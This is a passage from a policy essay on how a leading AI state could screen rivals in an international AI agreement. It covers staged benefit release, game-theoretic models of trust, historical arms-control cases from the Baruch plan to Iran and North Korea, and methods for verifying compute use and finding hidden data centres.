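| Belfield's allied project | The United States, with allies and companies | Separate frontier projects, after a pilot | Yes, but only once the projects merge |
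| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | National regulators, under the agency's supervision | Some secrecy at first, more when inspections start | Not much until the inspections |
| Ho and colleagues' Frontier AI Collaborative | An international public-private partnership | Little, unless access depends on accepting other rules | No, since it would gain access to AI |
| Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project | The project, with developers controlling access to their models | Researchers' time and some access to models, from the start | Hardly, and it might learn something useful |
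| Hausenloy and colleagues' consortium | The member states together | All separate work on the most advanced AI, once the ban begins | Yes, unless it can hide a project |

Only the exclusive consortium requires a defector to give up its freedom of action from the start. The AI Safety Project may still be worth having, because it could make AI safer even if some members joined in bad faith. But a country's willingness to send researchers to it would be weak evidence of its plans.

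Spreading an exclusive consortium's data centres among its members, like the Authority's plants, would reassure a cooperator that the leader could not take everything. But each host could then seize the data centres on its territory. Baruch warned that a country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but only 12 months, or perhaps much less, if it seized one of the Authority's plants. A government that seized a joint data centre might have working chips and a trained model within hours. Splitting the model's weights between countries would reduce that danger, but would probably slow the model down.

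### What the leader gives up first

Baruch and Reagan both asked the Soviet Union to trust promises about what the United States would do later. A leading state that wants a cooperator to accept joint control has to give something up early enough for the cooperator to believe the offer.

In the example, if the leader promises everything for later, the cooperator needs 60% confidence, the same as when access might be cut off. If the leader provides 4 of the 10 at the start, the cooperator needs only 33%.

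Chips or model weights would be useful to a defector too, so instead of offering those, the leader could give up some of its freedom of action. It could pause its largest training run under outside inspection, or put some of its chips in joint custody. These steps would directly address a cooperator's fear of being dominated without giving a departing defector new hardware.

In 1946 the equivalent would have been to stop making bombs while the uranium survey went ahead. The State Department had already considered a looser sequence in a December 1945 plan, which would have allowed work on one stage to begin before the previous one was complete.

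Lindsay's conversation with Sobolev is the best evidence against this lesson. Lindsay left convinced that a halt in American bomb production would not have persuaded the Soviet Union to accept inspection, and what historians know about Stalin suggests that he was right. But a halt would have made it harder to attribute a Soviet refusal to fear of the growing American arsenal. The offer could therefore have been a better screen, even with no chance of producing an agreement.

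The leader has to give up something valuable in an early concession, or a leader acting in bad faith could make the same one. If a rival is a year behind and secretly keeps working at the same pace, a three-month pause by the leader would let it close a quarter of the gap. The leader could limit that risk by keeping the pause short and requiring the rival to open its declared data centres on the day the pause begins.

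## Conditionality: releasing benefits in stages

Conditionality means making benefits depend on continuing conduct. A rival that opens its data centres on the day the leader pauses a training run meets a condition of entry, which applies once, before the rival receives anything. A condition of continued benefit applies for as long as the agreement lasts, and the rival keeps its access only while it complies. The leader can therefore still react if a new government takes over or if the entry test turns out to have been too easy.

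Conditionality works only while the leader has something left to withhold. Suppose the penalty of 40 in the running example consists of 10 in forfeited access and 30 in sanctions. If the leader ships all the chips on the first day, a defector that is caught keeps them and loses only 30. Inspectors then need a 36% chance of catching the defector, instead of 30%, to make it refuse the offer.

### Starting small

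In a research proposal on how relationships develop, the economist Joel Watson suggested that partners who doubt each other should start small. A party that would not benefit from long-term cooperation may then cheat early, when the stakes are low. His example was arms reduction, where countries rarely make a huge agreement quickly because cheating by one side would be disastrous for the side that complied.

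*Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who are each unsure of the other. They jointly set the stakes, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray. In the best outcomes described in a companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, the stakes grow and good partners quickly become distinguishable from bad ones. Two good partners can end up cooperating no matter how pessimistic they are about each other at first.

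Even a pessimistic leader can start cooperating, because the first step can be as small as its pessimism requires. If it sees only a 5% chance that its rival is a cooperator, and would gain 10 from lasting cooperation, it expects to gain 0.5 by trying. It can therefore risk a first step in which it would lose about 0.5 if the rival cheated. This works only if the benefit can be divided into small pieces. A leader can lend a rival a few hundred chips, but it can't share a model's weights in stages because a twentieth of them would be useless.

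Separation is slower in Watson's 1999 model, where the schedule has to survive renegotiation. That assumption is probably closer to how states behave, since they often revise agreements partway through.

The size of the first release also affects how much the leader learns. Suppose the leader offers 10 units of access in two stages, and a defector gains 2 for every unit it holds when it cheats. The leader discovers any breach before the second stage and cancels that stage. If the first release is 3, the defector can gain 6 by cheating at once or 20 by waiting until it holds all 10. It cheats at once only if it values a later gain at less than 30% of the same gain today. That threshold rises to 50% with a first release of 5, and to 80% with a first release of 8. A larger first release therefore exposes more defectors, but each of them gains more.

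### Experiments on gradual trust

In *Building rational cooperation on their own* (2018), Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson looked for the best way to split a fixed total stake between two rounds of a game played by the same pair. In each round, a player could keep some tokens or give the partner three times as many. The pair did best if both gave, but each player did better by keeping. Either a computer or the players decided how much of the stake to save for the second round.

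Joint earnings peaked when about two-thirds of the stakes were in the second round. Players also learned to start small. In the 20-game sessions where they chose the split, the share who usually put more into the second round than the first rose from 36% in the first six games to 54% in the last six.

Saving still more for the second round did not help. When little is at stake at first, uncooperative players also give, because they want to be trusted later. Early cooperation is then a weaker sign of what a partner will do next, and the larger second round makes betrayal more tempting.

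A larger experiment tested whether small steps are better than none. In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) had 684 students play a game in which a sender decides whether to trust a receiver, who then repays the trust or takes the money. Some senders could choose low, medium or high trust, while others could choose only high trust or none. After each round, the pair had a 75% chance of playing another.

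Kartal and colleagues compared a trust game in which senders could start small with an all-or-nothing version. They scored each game from 0, if senders never trusted, to 1, if senders always trusted fully and receivers always repaid. The gradual game did better in only one of four settings, where three of every eight receivers were computers that never repaid and senders gained little even when repaid. It scored 0.13 there, against 0.01 for the all-or-nothing game. Where trust was least risky, the gradual game scored lower, 0.33 against 0.46, because senders wasted rounds on small tests. Starting small therefore seems to suit an AI agreement between rivals better than one between allies.

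The students also behaved much as defectors would. In that least risky setting, human receivers repaid low trust 59% of the time in the opening round, but high trust only 24% of the time. A receiver who plans to take the money eventually has good reason to repay a small amount first, so a government would learn fairly little from watching its rival honour a small commitment.

Small steps may do more for states that would cooperate but fear that others won't. *One Step at a Time*, an experiment with 256 people in Beijing (registered by Nikolov, 2015), had groups decide whether to contribute to a shared project. Groups whose required contribution rose gradually coordinated better at the highest level than groups that started there or jumped to it. In such a game, nobody gains by holding back if everyone else contributes, so the only obstacle is doubt about whether the others will.

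In an online experiment, *Gradualism in a principal agent interaction*, starting small gave agents a stronger incentive to protect their reputations, and the people relying on them earned more. This should do more to constrain defectors than to expose them. *Incremental Approaches to Establishing Trust* (Kurzban and Rigdon, 2008) reported mixed results for gradualism. Governments also have more at stake than the students in Kartal and colleagues' experiment, who earned about €33 each.

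### Yoder's two models

A leader whose advantage is shrinking also faces the problem that a rising rival can behave well until it is too strong to stop. Yoder has modelled two ways a declining state could make that good behaviour more informative.

In *Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism* (Yoder 2019), a declining state withdraws from a region, which removes a constraint on a rising state. A hostile rising state is then more likely to try to change the regional order at once, while a benign one leaves it alone. The declining state can oppose a hostile state and accommodate a benign one. Yoder argues that the declining state should withdraw early, while it is still strong.

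The argument holds only if a hostile rising state wants something in that region enough to reveal its hostility to get it. The declining state must also be able to see what happens and still be strong enough to respond. In AI, the leading state might relax its limits on rented compute while it is two years ahead, and watch whether the rival starts a forbidden training run. This test would be too risky if the lead were only two months.

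In *Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder 2019), the declining state instead keeps up limited containment, short of war, even when the rising state cooperates. A hostile rising state then gains less by pretending to be benign, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. In the model, this evidence is strong enough to keep the declining state from starting a preventive war even when it expects a large shift in power.

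Similarly, if the leader in the chip example holds back its newest chips, so that access is worth 7 instead of 10, the cooperator still joins and a 25% chance of detection is enough to keep the defector out.

A drawback of limited containment is that states with compatible goals still compete to some extent. Yoder also assumes that containment does not turn a benign rising state hostile. That is a strong assumption for AI, given Beijing's complaints about the November chip rules.

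The historical cases in Yoder's dissertation, *The Uncertainty of Decline* (2013), include two withdrawals with opposite results. Britain pulled back from the Western Hemisphere around 1900 and became friendlier with the United States. The United States pulled back from Eastern Europe in the 1940s, and the Cold War followed. Yoder found that the cases largely supported the theory, but that leaders mostly did not realize how much they could learn from such moves. The cases are therefore weak evidence that a government could use the method on purpose.

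### North Korea and the Agreed Framework

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. The inspectors soon found that the country's nuclear waste did not match the plutonium it had declared, which suggested that it had made more, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). American satellite images showed two undeclared buildings of a kind usually used to store such waste. North Korea had planted trees to disguise them, according to a United Nations account.

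North Korea refused to let inspectors into the buildings, saying they were military. In a United Nations (1995) conference document, it insisted that the waste came from a basic plutonium experiment, which it had already explained to the head of the IAEA. But in May 1994 it hastily unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that prevented inspectors from reconstructing the reactor's history.

The Agreed Framework of October 1994 ended the crisis with a staged exchange. North Korea would freeze its plutonium reactors, and an American-led consortium would supply fuel oil and build two light-water reactors, from which it is harder to take plutonium undetected. North Korea would begin dismantling its old reactors when the first new one was complete and finish when the second was.

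*Normalization by Other Means* (Lawrence, 2020) explains why the United States and North Korea chose nuclear reactors, even though coal or oil plants would have been quicker and cheaper. Plutonium was North Korea's only bargaining chip, and it feared that the United States would lose interest once it gave the plutonium up. Reactors would cost billions of dollars and need foreign fuel and expertise for decades, which would give the builders a reason to maintain the relationship. Each side would take steps that were hard to reverse but could still withhold the final benefit.

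North Korea did not want to answer the questions from 1992 until it saw real progress on the reactors. But American law barred delivery of the reactors' nuclear parts to a country in dispute with the IAEA. So the negotiators agreed that the consortium would build a significant part of the first reactor, and North Korea would then have to satisfy the inspectors before the key nuclear parts arrived. This kept the talks going but postponed the most revealing test for years.

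The agreement collapsed before it reached this test. The first reactor was due in 2003, but workers did not pour its concrete until August 2002, and the nuclear parts were not due until mid-2005. American deliveries of fuel oil were often late too. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. The consortium then stopped the oil shipments. North Korea ended the freeze and expelled the inspectors that December, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

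North Korea froze one route to the bomb and secretly explored another, which fits two explanations. It may have been a defector that planned to cheat all along, or it may have been hedging against an American government that kept missing deliveries. Lawrence leans towards the second, because North Korea's nuclear activity rose and fell as the reactor project's prospects changed.

The framework did constrain North Korea, whose plutonium complex had been on course to produce about thirty bombs' worth of material a year. Lawrence estimates that North Korea had given up more than 98% of that capacity by the time the framework collapsed. But the framework was much weaker as a screen. A defector could pass every test at the frozen reactors while working on uranium elsewhere, so it did not have to choose between cheating early and waiting.

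### The 2015 Iran deal and snapback

Six years after the failed fuel swap, Iran agreed to strict limits on uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions in stages. Most of the relief came in January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and shipped out most of its enriched uranium. Some limits would expire after ten or fifteen years.

The deal also had an unusual penalty called snapback. Any participant could report serious non-compliance to the UN Security Council. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. The veto, which had worried Baruch in 1946, made punishment easier here because Russia or China could not use it to protect Iran.

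But snapback protected only one side. In May 2018 Donald Trump withdrew from the deal and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the limits. Iran's only automatic remedy was to stop complying. It gradually enriched more uranium and cooperated less with inspectors, as Veja's *A condição do Irã para permitir inspeções nucleares da ONU no país* (2026) recounts.

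Iran's compliance with the nuclear deal before 2018 did not show whether it was a cooperator or a defector waiting for the limits to expire, because either would have complied. The two would have behaved differently only once the limits expired, and the United States withdrew from the deal before then.

In August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites, Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback, which restored UN sanctions in September. Russia and China rejected the move. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and on 14 June Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum that opened 60 days of talks. According to Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026), the economic relief Iran wanted depended partly on the divided Security Council. Snapback's designers had made sanctions very easy to restore, but this left them hard to lift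 as a reward.

Inspectors have still not returned to Iran's bombed nuclear sites. On 15 November 2026 Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). The IAEA does not know what has happened to 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which could be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Gharibabadi suspected the request for access was meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. A government would refuse inspection if it were hiding a bomb programme, but also if it expected the findings to guide the next air strike.

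Qatar has proposed that Iran readmit inspectors in exchange for sanctions relief, according to The Jerusalem Post. Iran may give little weight to a promise of relief. The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) argued that the United States had punished Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya even when they took steps to limit their nuclear programmes. If a state expects the same treatment whether or not it complies, releasing benefits in stages gives it no reason to comply.

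### A staged AI offer

An AI leader could begin with benefits that it can withdraw easily and that help a defector least. Each stage might last six months or a year:

| Stage | What the leader provides | What the rival must do to reach the next stage | What the leader can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | A short pause in its largest training run | Declare its data centres and open them | The pause |
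| 1 | Hosted tools for medicine and science | Let inspectors into a site they choose that is not on its list | All of it, within hours |
| 2 | Supervised use of a general model | Account for its chip purchases and let inspectors interview engineers | All of it, except answers the rival has saved |
| 3 | Rented compute, renewed every month | Put its largest clusters into joint custody | All future use |
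| 4 | More chips, in jointly run data centres | Keep passing inspections | Whatever the rival cannot seize |

The early benefits are safe, so they give defectors little reason to reveal themselves. No government would abandon a long-term plan to win the AI race in order to misuse a tool for reading medical scans. The early stages therefore have to expose defectors by requiring access to what they would hide, which is why the visit to an undeclared site comes so soon. North Korea failed a test of this kind within a year, but the Agreed Framework delayed the next one so long that it never took place.

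The leader can keep cooperators that fear spying in the agreement by matching each demanding test with a concession of its own, like the pause at entry. Penalties should also apply to both sides, so that neither has to abandon the whole agreement over one dispute. If the rival fails a test, it loses the latest benefit, and if the leader misses a delivery, the rival can suspend the latest right to inspect until the delivery arrives.

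The leader should also avoid improving its terms for a rival that holds out. Bas and Coe (2018) studied deals to stop states from getting nuclear weapons and predicted that such deals are most likely when a programme is either rudimentary or close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse an early deal and continue its programme. The historical record supported these predictions.

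Even a cooperator might hold out in this way. In the example, it nets 6 by accepting an offer of 10 today. If it expects an offer of 14 next year, which would net it 10, it will wait unless it values a payoff next year at less than 60% of the same payoff today. An AI company's rapid progress could easily create such expectations, since each new model makes the access that the leader can offer more valuable.

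### The patient defector

The main objection to releasing benefits in stages is that a patient defector will pass every test until it reaches the stage where it gains most from cheating. To make such a state cheat at the start, the leader would have to raise the stakes so slowly that waiting was not worthwhile.

Suppose a defector values a gain at the next stage at 90% of the same gain now. It will wait if the gain grows by more than about 11% from one stage to the next. To keep it from waiting, a leader that began by releasing 3 would need at least 12 further steps to reach 10, which would take six years at two steps a year. If the defector valued a gain at the next stage only half as much as the same gain now, two further steps would be enough. The benefits a defector receives while it waits make it more willing to wait, so the real schedule would have to be even slower.

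An AI leader does not fully control how quickly a rival's potential gain from cheating grows. Even if the leader releases nothing, better training methods can increase that gain by letting the rival do more with the chips it already has, so a six-year release schedule could be obsolete after one year.

Patience does have one advantage for the leader, because a patient government also cares more about losing future benefits. With the offer of 14, and treating payoffs as yearly, the defector gets 10 a year by complying and 8 by racing alone, so membership is worth an extra 2 a year. Suppose it could cheat once for a prize of 20 and would then lose its membership, with no other penalty. It would keep complying if it valued each year's payoff at more than about 91% of the previous year's. With a prize of 100, the threshold would be about 98%.

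Staging thus tends to expose impatient defectors and can restrain very patient ones, as long as the prize stays modest. It is weakest against a government that is patient enough to pass the early tests but would give up years of benefits for one large gain, such as a decisive strategic advantage. The leader can make waiting less rewarding by avoiding a final handover. If it promises the weights of a leading model, a defector can wait to receive them before breaking the agreement. If it instead rents out compute on monthly renewals, a defector always has future access to lose.

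## Verification: making it unprofitable to join and cheat

Each stage of such an offer depends on someone noticing when the rival breaks the rules. Verification is how members of an agreement check whether the others are complying. In the running example, it determines the chance of detection, q, which must be above 0.30 for a defector to refuse an offer of 10.

Verification can therefore keep a defector out before inspections begin, but only if the defector expects it to work. This gives the leader a reason to show how much it can detect. Revealing all its methods would help the defector hide, so the leader has to convince other states that the methods work without explaining all of them.

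### Declared sites and hidden sites

At a declared site, inspectors know where the chips are and have to work out what the state is using them for. They also have to find any sites that the state left off its list.

A defector will cheat wherever inspectors are least likely to catch it. If they would catch 90% of forbidden training runs at declared sites but only 10% of those at hidden ones, then q is 10%, and spending more on the declared sites will not raise it.

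Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements and found that they focus mainly on declared sites. They consider hidden sites the harder problem. If inspectors cannot tell what the chips at a declared site are doing, they can have the power cut off as a last resort, but they cannot do this at a site they have not found.

Several methods could help with one job or both. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 of them by how close they are to practical use, and the last column below draws mainly on those ratings:

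| Method | What it could detect | How a state might evade it | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Chips that never reach a declared site | Keep chips made before tracking began, or smuggle new ones | Trade data usable now, a full registry fairly soon |
| Data-centre inspection | Undeclared hardware at a known site | Do the forbidden work elsewhere | Usable now |
| Checks on declared workloads | A forbidden training run on declared chips | Disguise the run or split it between sites | Usable with honest operators, unproven against dishonest ones |
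| Hardware-enabled controls | Forbidden use of a chip, or its removal to another country | Tamper with the chip, or use older ones | Location checks fairly soon, the rest after years of research |
| Satellites and other intelligence | Large hidden data centres | Build small, or inside an ordinary industrial site | Usable now for large sites |
| Whistleblowers | Any secret project, and what it is for | Employ few people and watch them closely | Usable now, but unpredictable |

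### Checking declared sites

Physical inspection is the simplest of these methods and has the longest record in arms control. Inspectors can count the chips, look at how they are connected and take some away for testing. But they see only what is in the building on the day they visit, and inspecting hundreds of data centres would take many trained people.

Inspectors can check what the chips have been doing by looking at the traces that training leaves, such as steady high power use and heavy traffic between chips. Ansari describes software that used such signals to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. The operators in that case had no reason to disguise their work, and nobody has systematically tested the software against people who do.

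A stronger check is to repeat some of the training. The developer saves copies of the model during training, along with a record of the data used, and inspectors rerun a few stretches to see whether they get the same result. To hide a forbidden run, a state would have to invent records of other work to account for the missing computing time, and the rerun would have to match those records. Researchers have not yet developed secure and efficient ways to run this check on the largest models.

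False alarms matter as well as missed violations, because they can deter honest states from joining. Without false alarms, the cooperator in the example gains 4 more by joining than by refusing. It loses 40 if it is wrongly punished, so it will refuse to join if the chance of a false alarm is above 10%. Ansari points out that no published study has measured how often power data alone would lead to a false accusation.

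Hardware-enabled controls would build some of the checking into the chip. In one design, each chip has thousands of small security blocks, each with an allowance that runs down as the chip works. The chip stops working properly unless an authority renews the allowance. In another, a second processor monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip, and both sit in a sealed case. If someone breaks the seal, the second processor erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the AI chip.

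Nvidia's H100 chips already count their own calculations, but the company designed those counters for debugging, and an owner could interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. Even if chipmakers started now, most chips would not have them until between 2032 and 2034. A defector could also keep a stock of older chips without them.

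Checking a chip's location is easier. Servers in known places send the chip a coded message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Setting up and running a network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million over several years.

No chip could resist every attack by a government that has it in a laboratory. Ansari argues that controls only need to make tampering visible, as the IAEA's seals do at nuclear sites. This seems a sensible standard for screening, because a defector that cannot tamper without leaving evidence has to expect inspectors to find it.

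Harack, Trager and colleagues give a similar timetable in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judge that states could not reliably verify rules about computations in data centres today, but could after about five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about verifying detailed rules for AI in weapons, because weapons are mobile and no army wants a rival to examine them.

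### Finding hidden sites

The search for hidden data centres can start with the chips, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. China's own chip factories would have to accept the same tracking.

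*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests a cheap way to check on chips after their sale. The exporter would ask a buyer, at short notice, to return randomly chosen chips. A buyer that had passed them on to a secret project would struggle to produce them. The paper also suggests using export controls to test methods that a later AI agreement would need.

Chips already in circulation are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Most of those probably belong to ordinary businesses, but a million chips could fill 1,000 hidden sites of 1,000 chips each.

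Satellites are good at finding large data centres, mainly because of the cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large chillers or cooling towers that look odd on a building of its size. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. A hundred chips fit into a 12-metre shipping container. One image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

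That is a single study using public images, and intelligence agencies can probably do better, but nobody in the sample was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although a site near 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

The danger from a site that satellites miss depends on where the agreement sets its cap on training. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed have caps ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and might achieve 40% of that in training. A hidden site would then need roughly this long to reach each cap:

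| Cap on training | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

Satellites are therefore much more useful for enforcing the highest cap, since breaking it within a few years would take a site large enough for them to have a good chance of finding it. They are a poor way to enforce the lowest cap, the one in MIRI's draft treaty, because a site the size of a small hotel could break it in a month. A strict cap leaves less room for dangerous models but needs much better detection. As training methods improve, an agreement may also have to lower its cap, which would make hidden sites harder to find.

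Insiders can reveal what satellites miss. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one from inspectors for years. The inspectors learned the truth only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. A defection like this can expose even a very well hidden project, but an inspectorate cannot plan on one.

Combining methods raises the chance of detection. If chip records and whistleblowers each had a 10% chance of exposing a hidden site and satellites had a 15% chance, together they would have a 31% chance, just enough to keep the defector out. This assumes that the methods fail independently. But a small site is harder to see from above, needs fewer chips and employs fewer people who might talk, so all three could easily fail together.

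### How quickly inspectors find out

If inspectors have a 10% chance of detecting a secret project each year, they have a 41% chance of detecting it over five years, since 1 − 0.9^5 is about 0.41. That is enough to keep the defector from joining the agreement if its project takes five years. If the project takes two years, the chance of detection is only 19%, and joining and cheating is worth 14.6 to the defector, compared with 8 for refusing to join.

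With the same inspectors, the defector stays out of the agreement only if it needs at least three and a half years to succeed. To deter a two-year project, inspectors would need a 16% chance each year of finding it. For a six-month project, they would need a 51% chance each year. AI is making software development and research much faster, so inspectors who were good enough when states signed may not stay good enough.

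The calculation also assumes that each year brings a fresh chance of discovery. This is reasonable for whistleblowers, because an engineer who was loyal last year may change his mind. It is less reasonable for satellites, because analysts who mistake a secret facility for a hotel this year will probably make the same mistake next year.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study the effect of delay in a model of two AI companies. Each company earns more from better AI models, but if the leader's models get too far ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each can race or "pace", which means advancing no faster than safety research. When the risk is in a middle range, each has a reason to pace if it expects the other to start racing as soon as it sees a breach.

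Companies often use their best models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, L, before a company can see its rival's progress. If safety research advances at a fraction g of the companies' top speed, a company that starts racing in secret gains a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival can react. With g at one half and a lag of one year, the lead equals six months of work at top speed, and the rival cannot close it by racing too.

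When the risk of disaster is low, the companies in the model cannot sustain pacing however short the lag is. When the risk is high enough, they can sustain it with any lag, because each wants to avoid the disaster whatever the other does. In between, they can sustain it only if the lag is below some limit. Transparency therefore helps most when companies are worried about disaster but still tempted to get ahead. Even then, both may race because each expects the other to.

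In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies have no hidden types, and each is certain to learn of a breach once the lag is over. Governments could not count on detecting every breach. But the two economists think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, and both settings share the basic problem that a defector may not mind being exposed after it has built a lasting lead.

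They suggest shortening the lag with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and track the progress of its unreleased models. This would help at declared laboratories but not at hidden ones. According to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, embedded evaluators are still a proposal in the United States. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but current rules give independent evaluators no continuing role inside a laboratory.

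### Why honest states refuse inspectors

Unrestricted inspections could reassure two states that would both gain from limiting their weapons but fear that the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom agree to such inspections because inspectors who can see whether a state is cheating can usually see other things too, and a rival could use that information in an arms race or a war.

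In one model, a state may secretly arm while another monitors it. Deterring cheating requires a minimum amount of openness, but there is also a maximum that the inspected state can safely allow. Above that maximum, the monitoring state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. An agreement that relies on inspectors is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

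Coe and Vaynman show that a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspectors learned only whether the state was arming. With perfect monitoring, breaking the deal would start the same race that would have happened without one, and the rival could respond just as well, so neither state would lose anything by trying a deal. In this model, distrust prevents agreement only because inspections also let a rival spy.

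Suppose that, in the running example, inspectors could reach a 30% chance of detection only by visiting data centres that also serve the army and the intelligence services. The loss of secrets might raise the burden of complying, k, from 4 to 9. An offer of 10 then leaves the cooperator with 1, and it refuses because refusing is worth 2. The defector refuses too, so the leader learns nothing about either state, even though the inspections could have caught a cheat.

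The leader could offer more to make up for the lost secrets. With k at 9 for both types and a 30% chance of detection, an offer between 11 and 15 would attract the cooperator but not the defector. But if the leader provided the extra as chips, a defector could gain more by cheating. If each unit of access adds 1 to the prize, an offer of 15 would require a 35% chance of detection instead of 30%. Inspectors might then have to visit still more sensitive places, which would raise k again.

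### Three arms races

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the offices of the Special Security Office. Inspectors had reason to go to both, because the palaces were big enough to hide weapons work and the Special Security Office was in charge of concealing it. But that office also protected Saddam, who lived in the palaces.

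Saddam had good reason to worry, because the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took his obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Iraq was not a model cooperator, given its plans for later, but its obstruction was poor evidence about whether it had weapons at the time.

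Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships but failed to limit their armies and air forces. A battleship took years to build and was almost impossible to hide, so governments could rely on spies and newspapers. But a factory making airliners could quickly switch to bombers. France insisted on inspections, which Britain resisted.

Britain was hiding how far its stocks of war material had run down. Inspectors would have exposed what a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and French officials would have trusted that promise less if they had seen how little was left. A government may therefore refuse inspectors because it has too few weapons.

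The United States and the Soviet Union had the same difficulty in 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Earthquake sensors could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, as War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recounts. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. In the 1970s they were able to limit long-range missiles, largely because each could count the other's silos by satellite without permission.

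Satellites could not reliably track the mobile missiles covered by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range weapons, so the United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections at their own sites either. The two sides settled on narrower checks. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

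Soviet leaders also came to believe that their generals objected to inspections mainly to cover up waste and incompetence, and that the visits would have little effect on the balance of power. So the true burden of inspection can be smaller than a government says, or even believes. The leader in the example cannot observe k directly, and a cooperator that overestimates k will refuse for no good reason.

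Coe and Vaynman's cases show that governments worried about exposing secrets, but they are weaker evidence that this worry alone prevented agreement. In 1946, for example, Stalin probably had enough other reasons to refuse. Still, the same governments accepted limits on weapons they could count from a distance and rejected limits on weapons that required close inspection, which is hard to explain by fear of cheating alone.

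### Is AI too widely used to inspect?

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine which technologies make this trade-off worst by rating 24 military technologies on how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armies and businesses use them. Inspectors have to look closely when the uses look alike, and a close look reveals a lot about other things when the technology is widely used.

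When both are true, a technology falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone" for arms control. They put five technologies there, including drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites. States have made almost no agreements to limit them. The main exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections.

Nuclear technology falls outside the dead zone because it is used in few places. Civilian and military nuclear plants look much alike, so inspectors need to go inside, but they learn little there about the country's tanks, aircraft or other industries. In 1967, West Germany worried that Soviet inspectors would steal its nuclear technology, but it also saw that inspections would help convince Moscow that it was not building a bomb.

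AI has both problems, because the same model can plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army, and one data centre may serve hundreds of customers. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control military AI will face insurmountable difficulties, and suggest that states limit how they use it instead of what they possess. Other states can observe some uses, such as an attack, without an inspection, but only after the damage is done.

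A cap on the size of training runs avoids part of this problem. It applies to every run, so inspectors need to know how much computing a run used, but not whether the model is for a hospital or an air force. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the interwar years, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles instead of trying to distinguish lorries from military transport. A ban would have been much easier to check but would have wrecked a useful industry. A cap on training would also prevent some valuable civilian uses, although a high cap would affect only the largest developers.

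Even with the cap, inspectors who measure training in a data centre might learn secrets about military work done there or about a company's training methods. Governments could reduce the risk by keeping large training runs away from sensitive sites.

### Checking compliance without seeing everything

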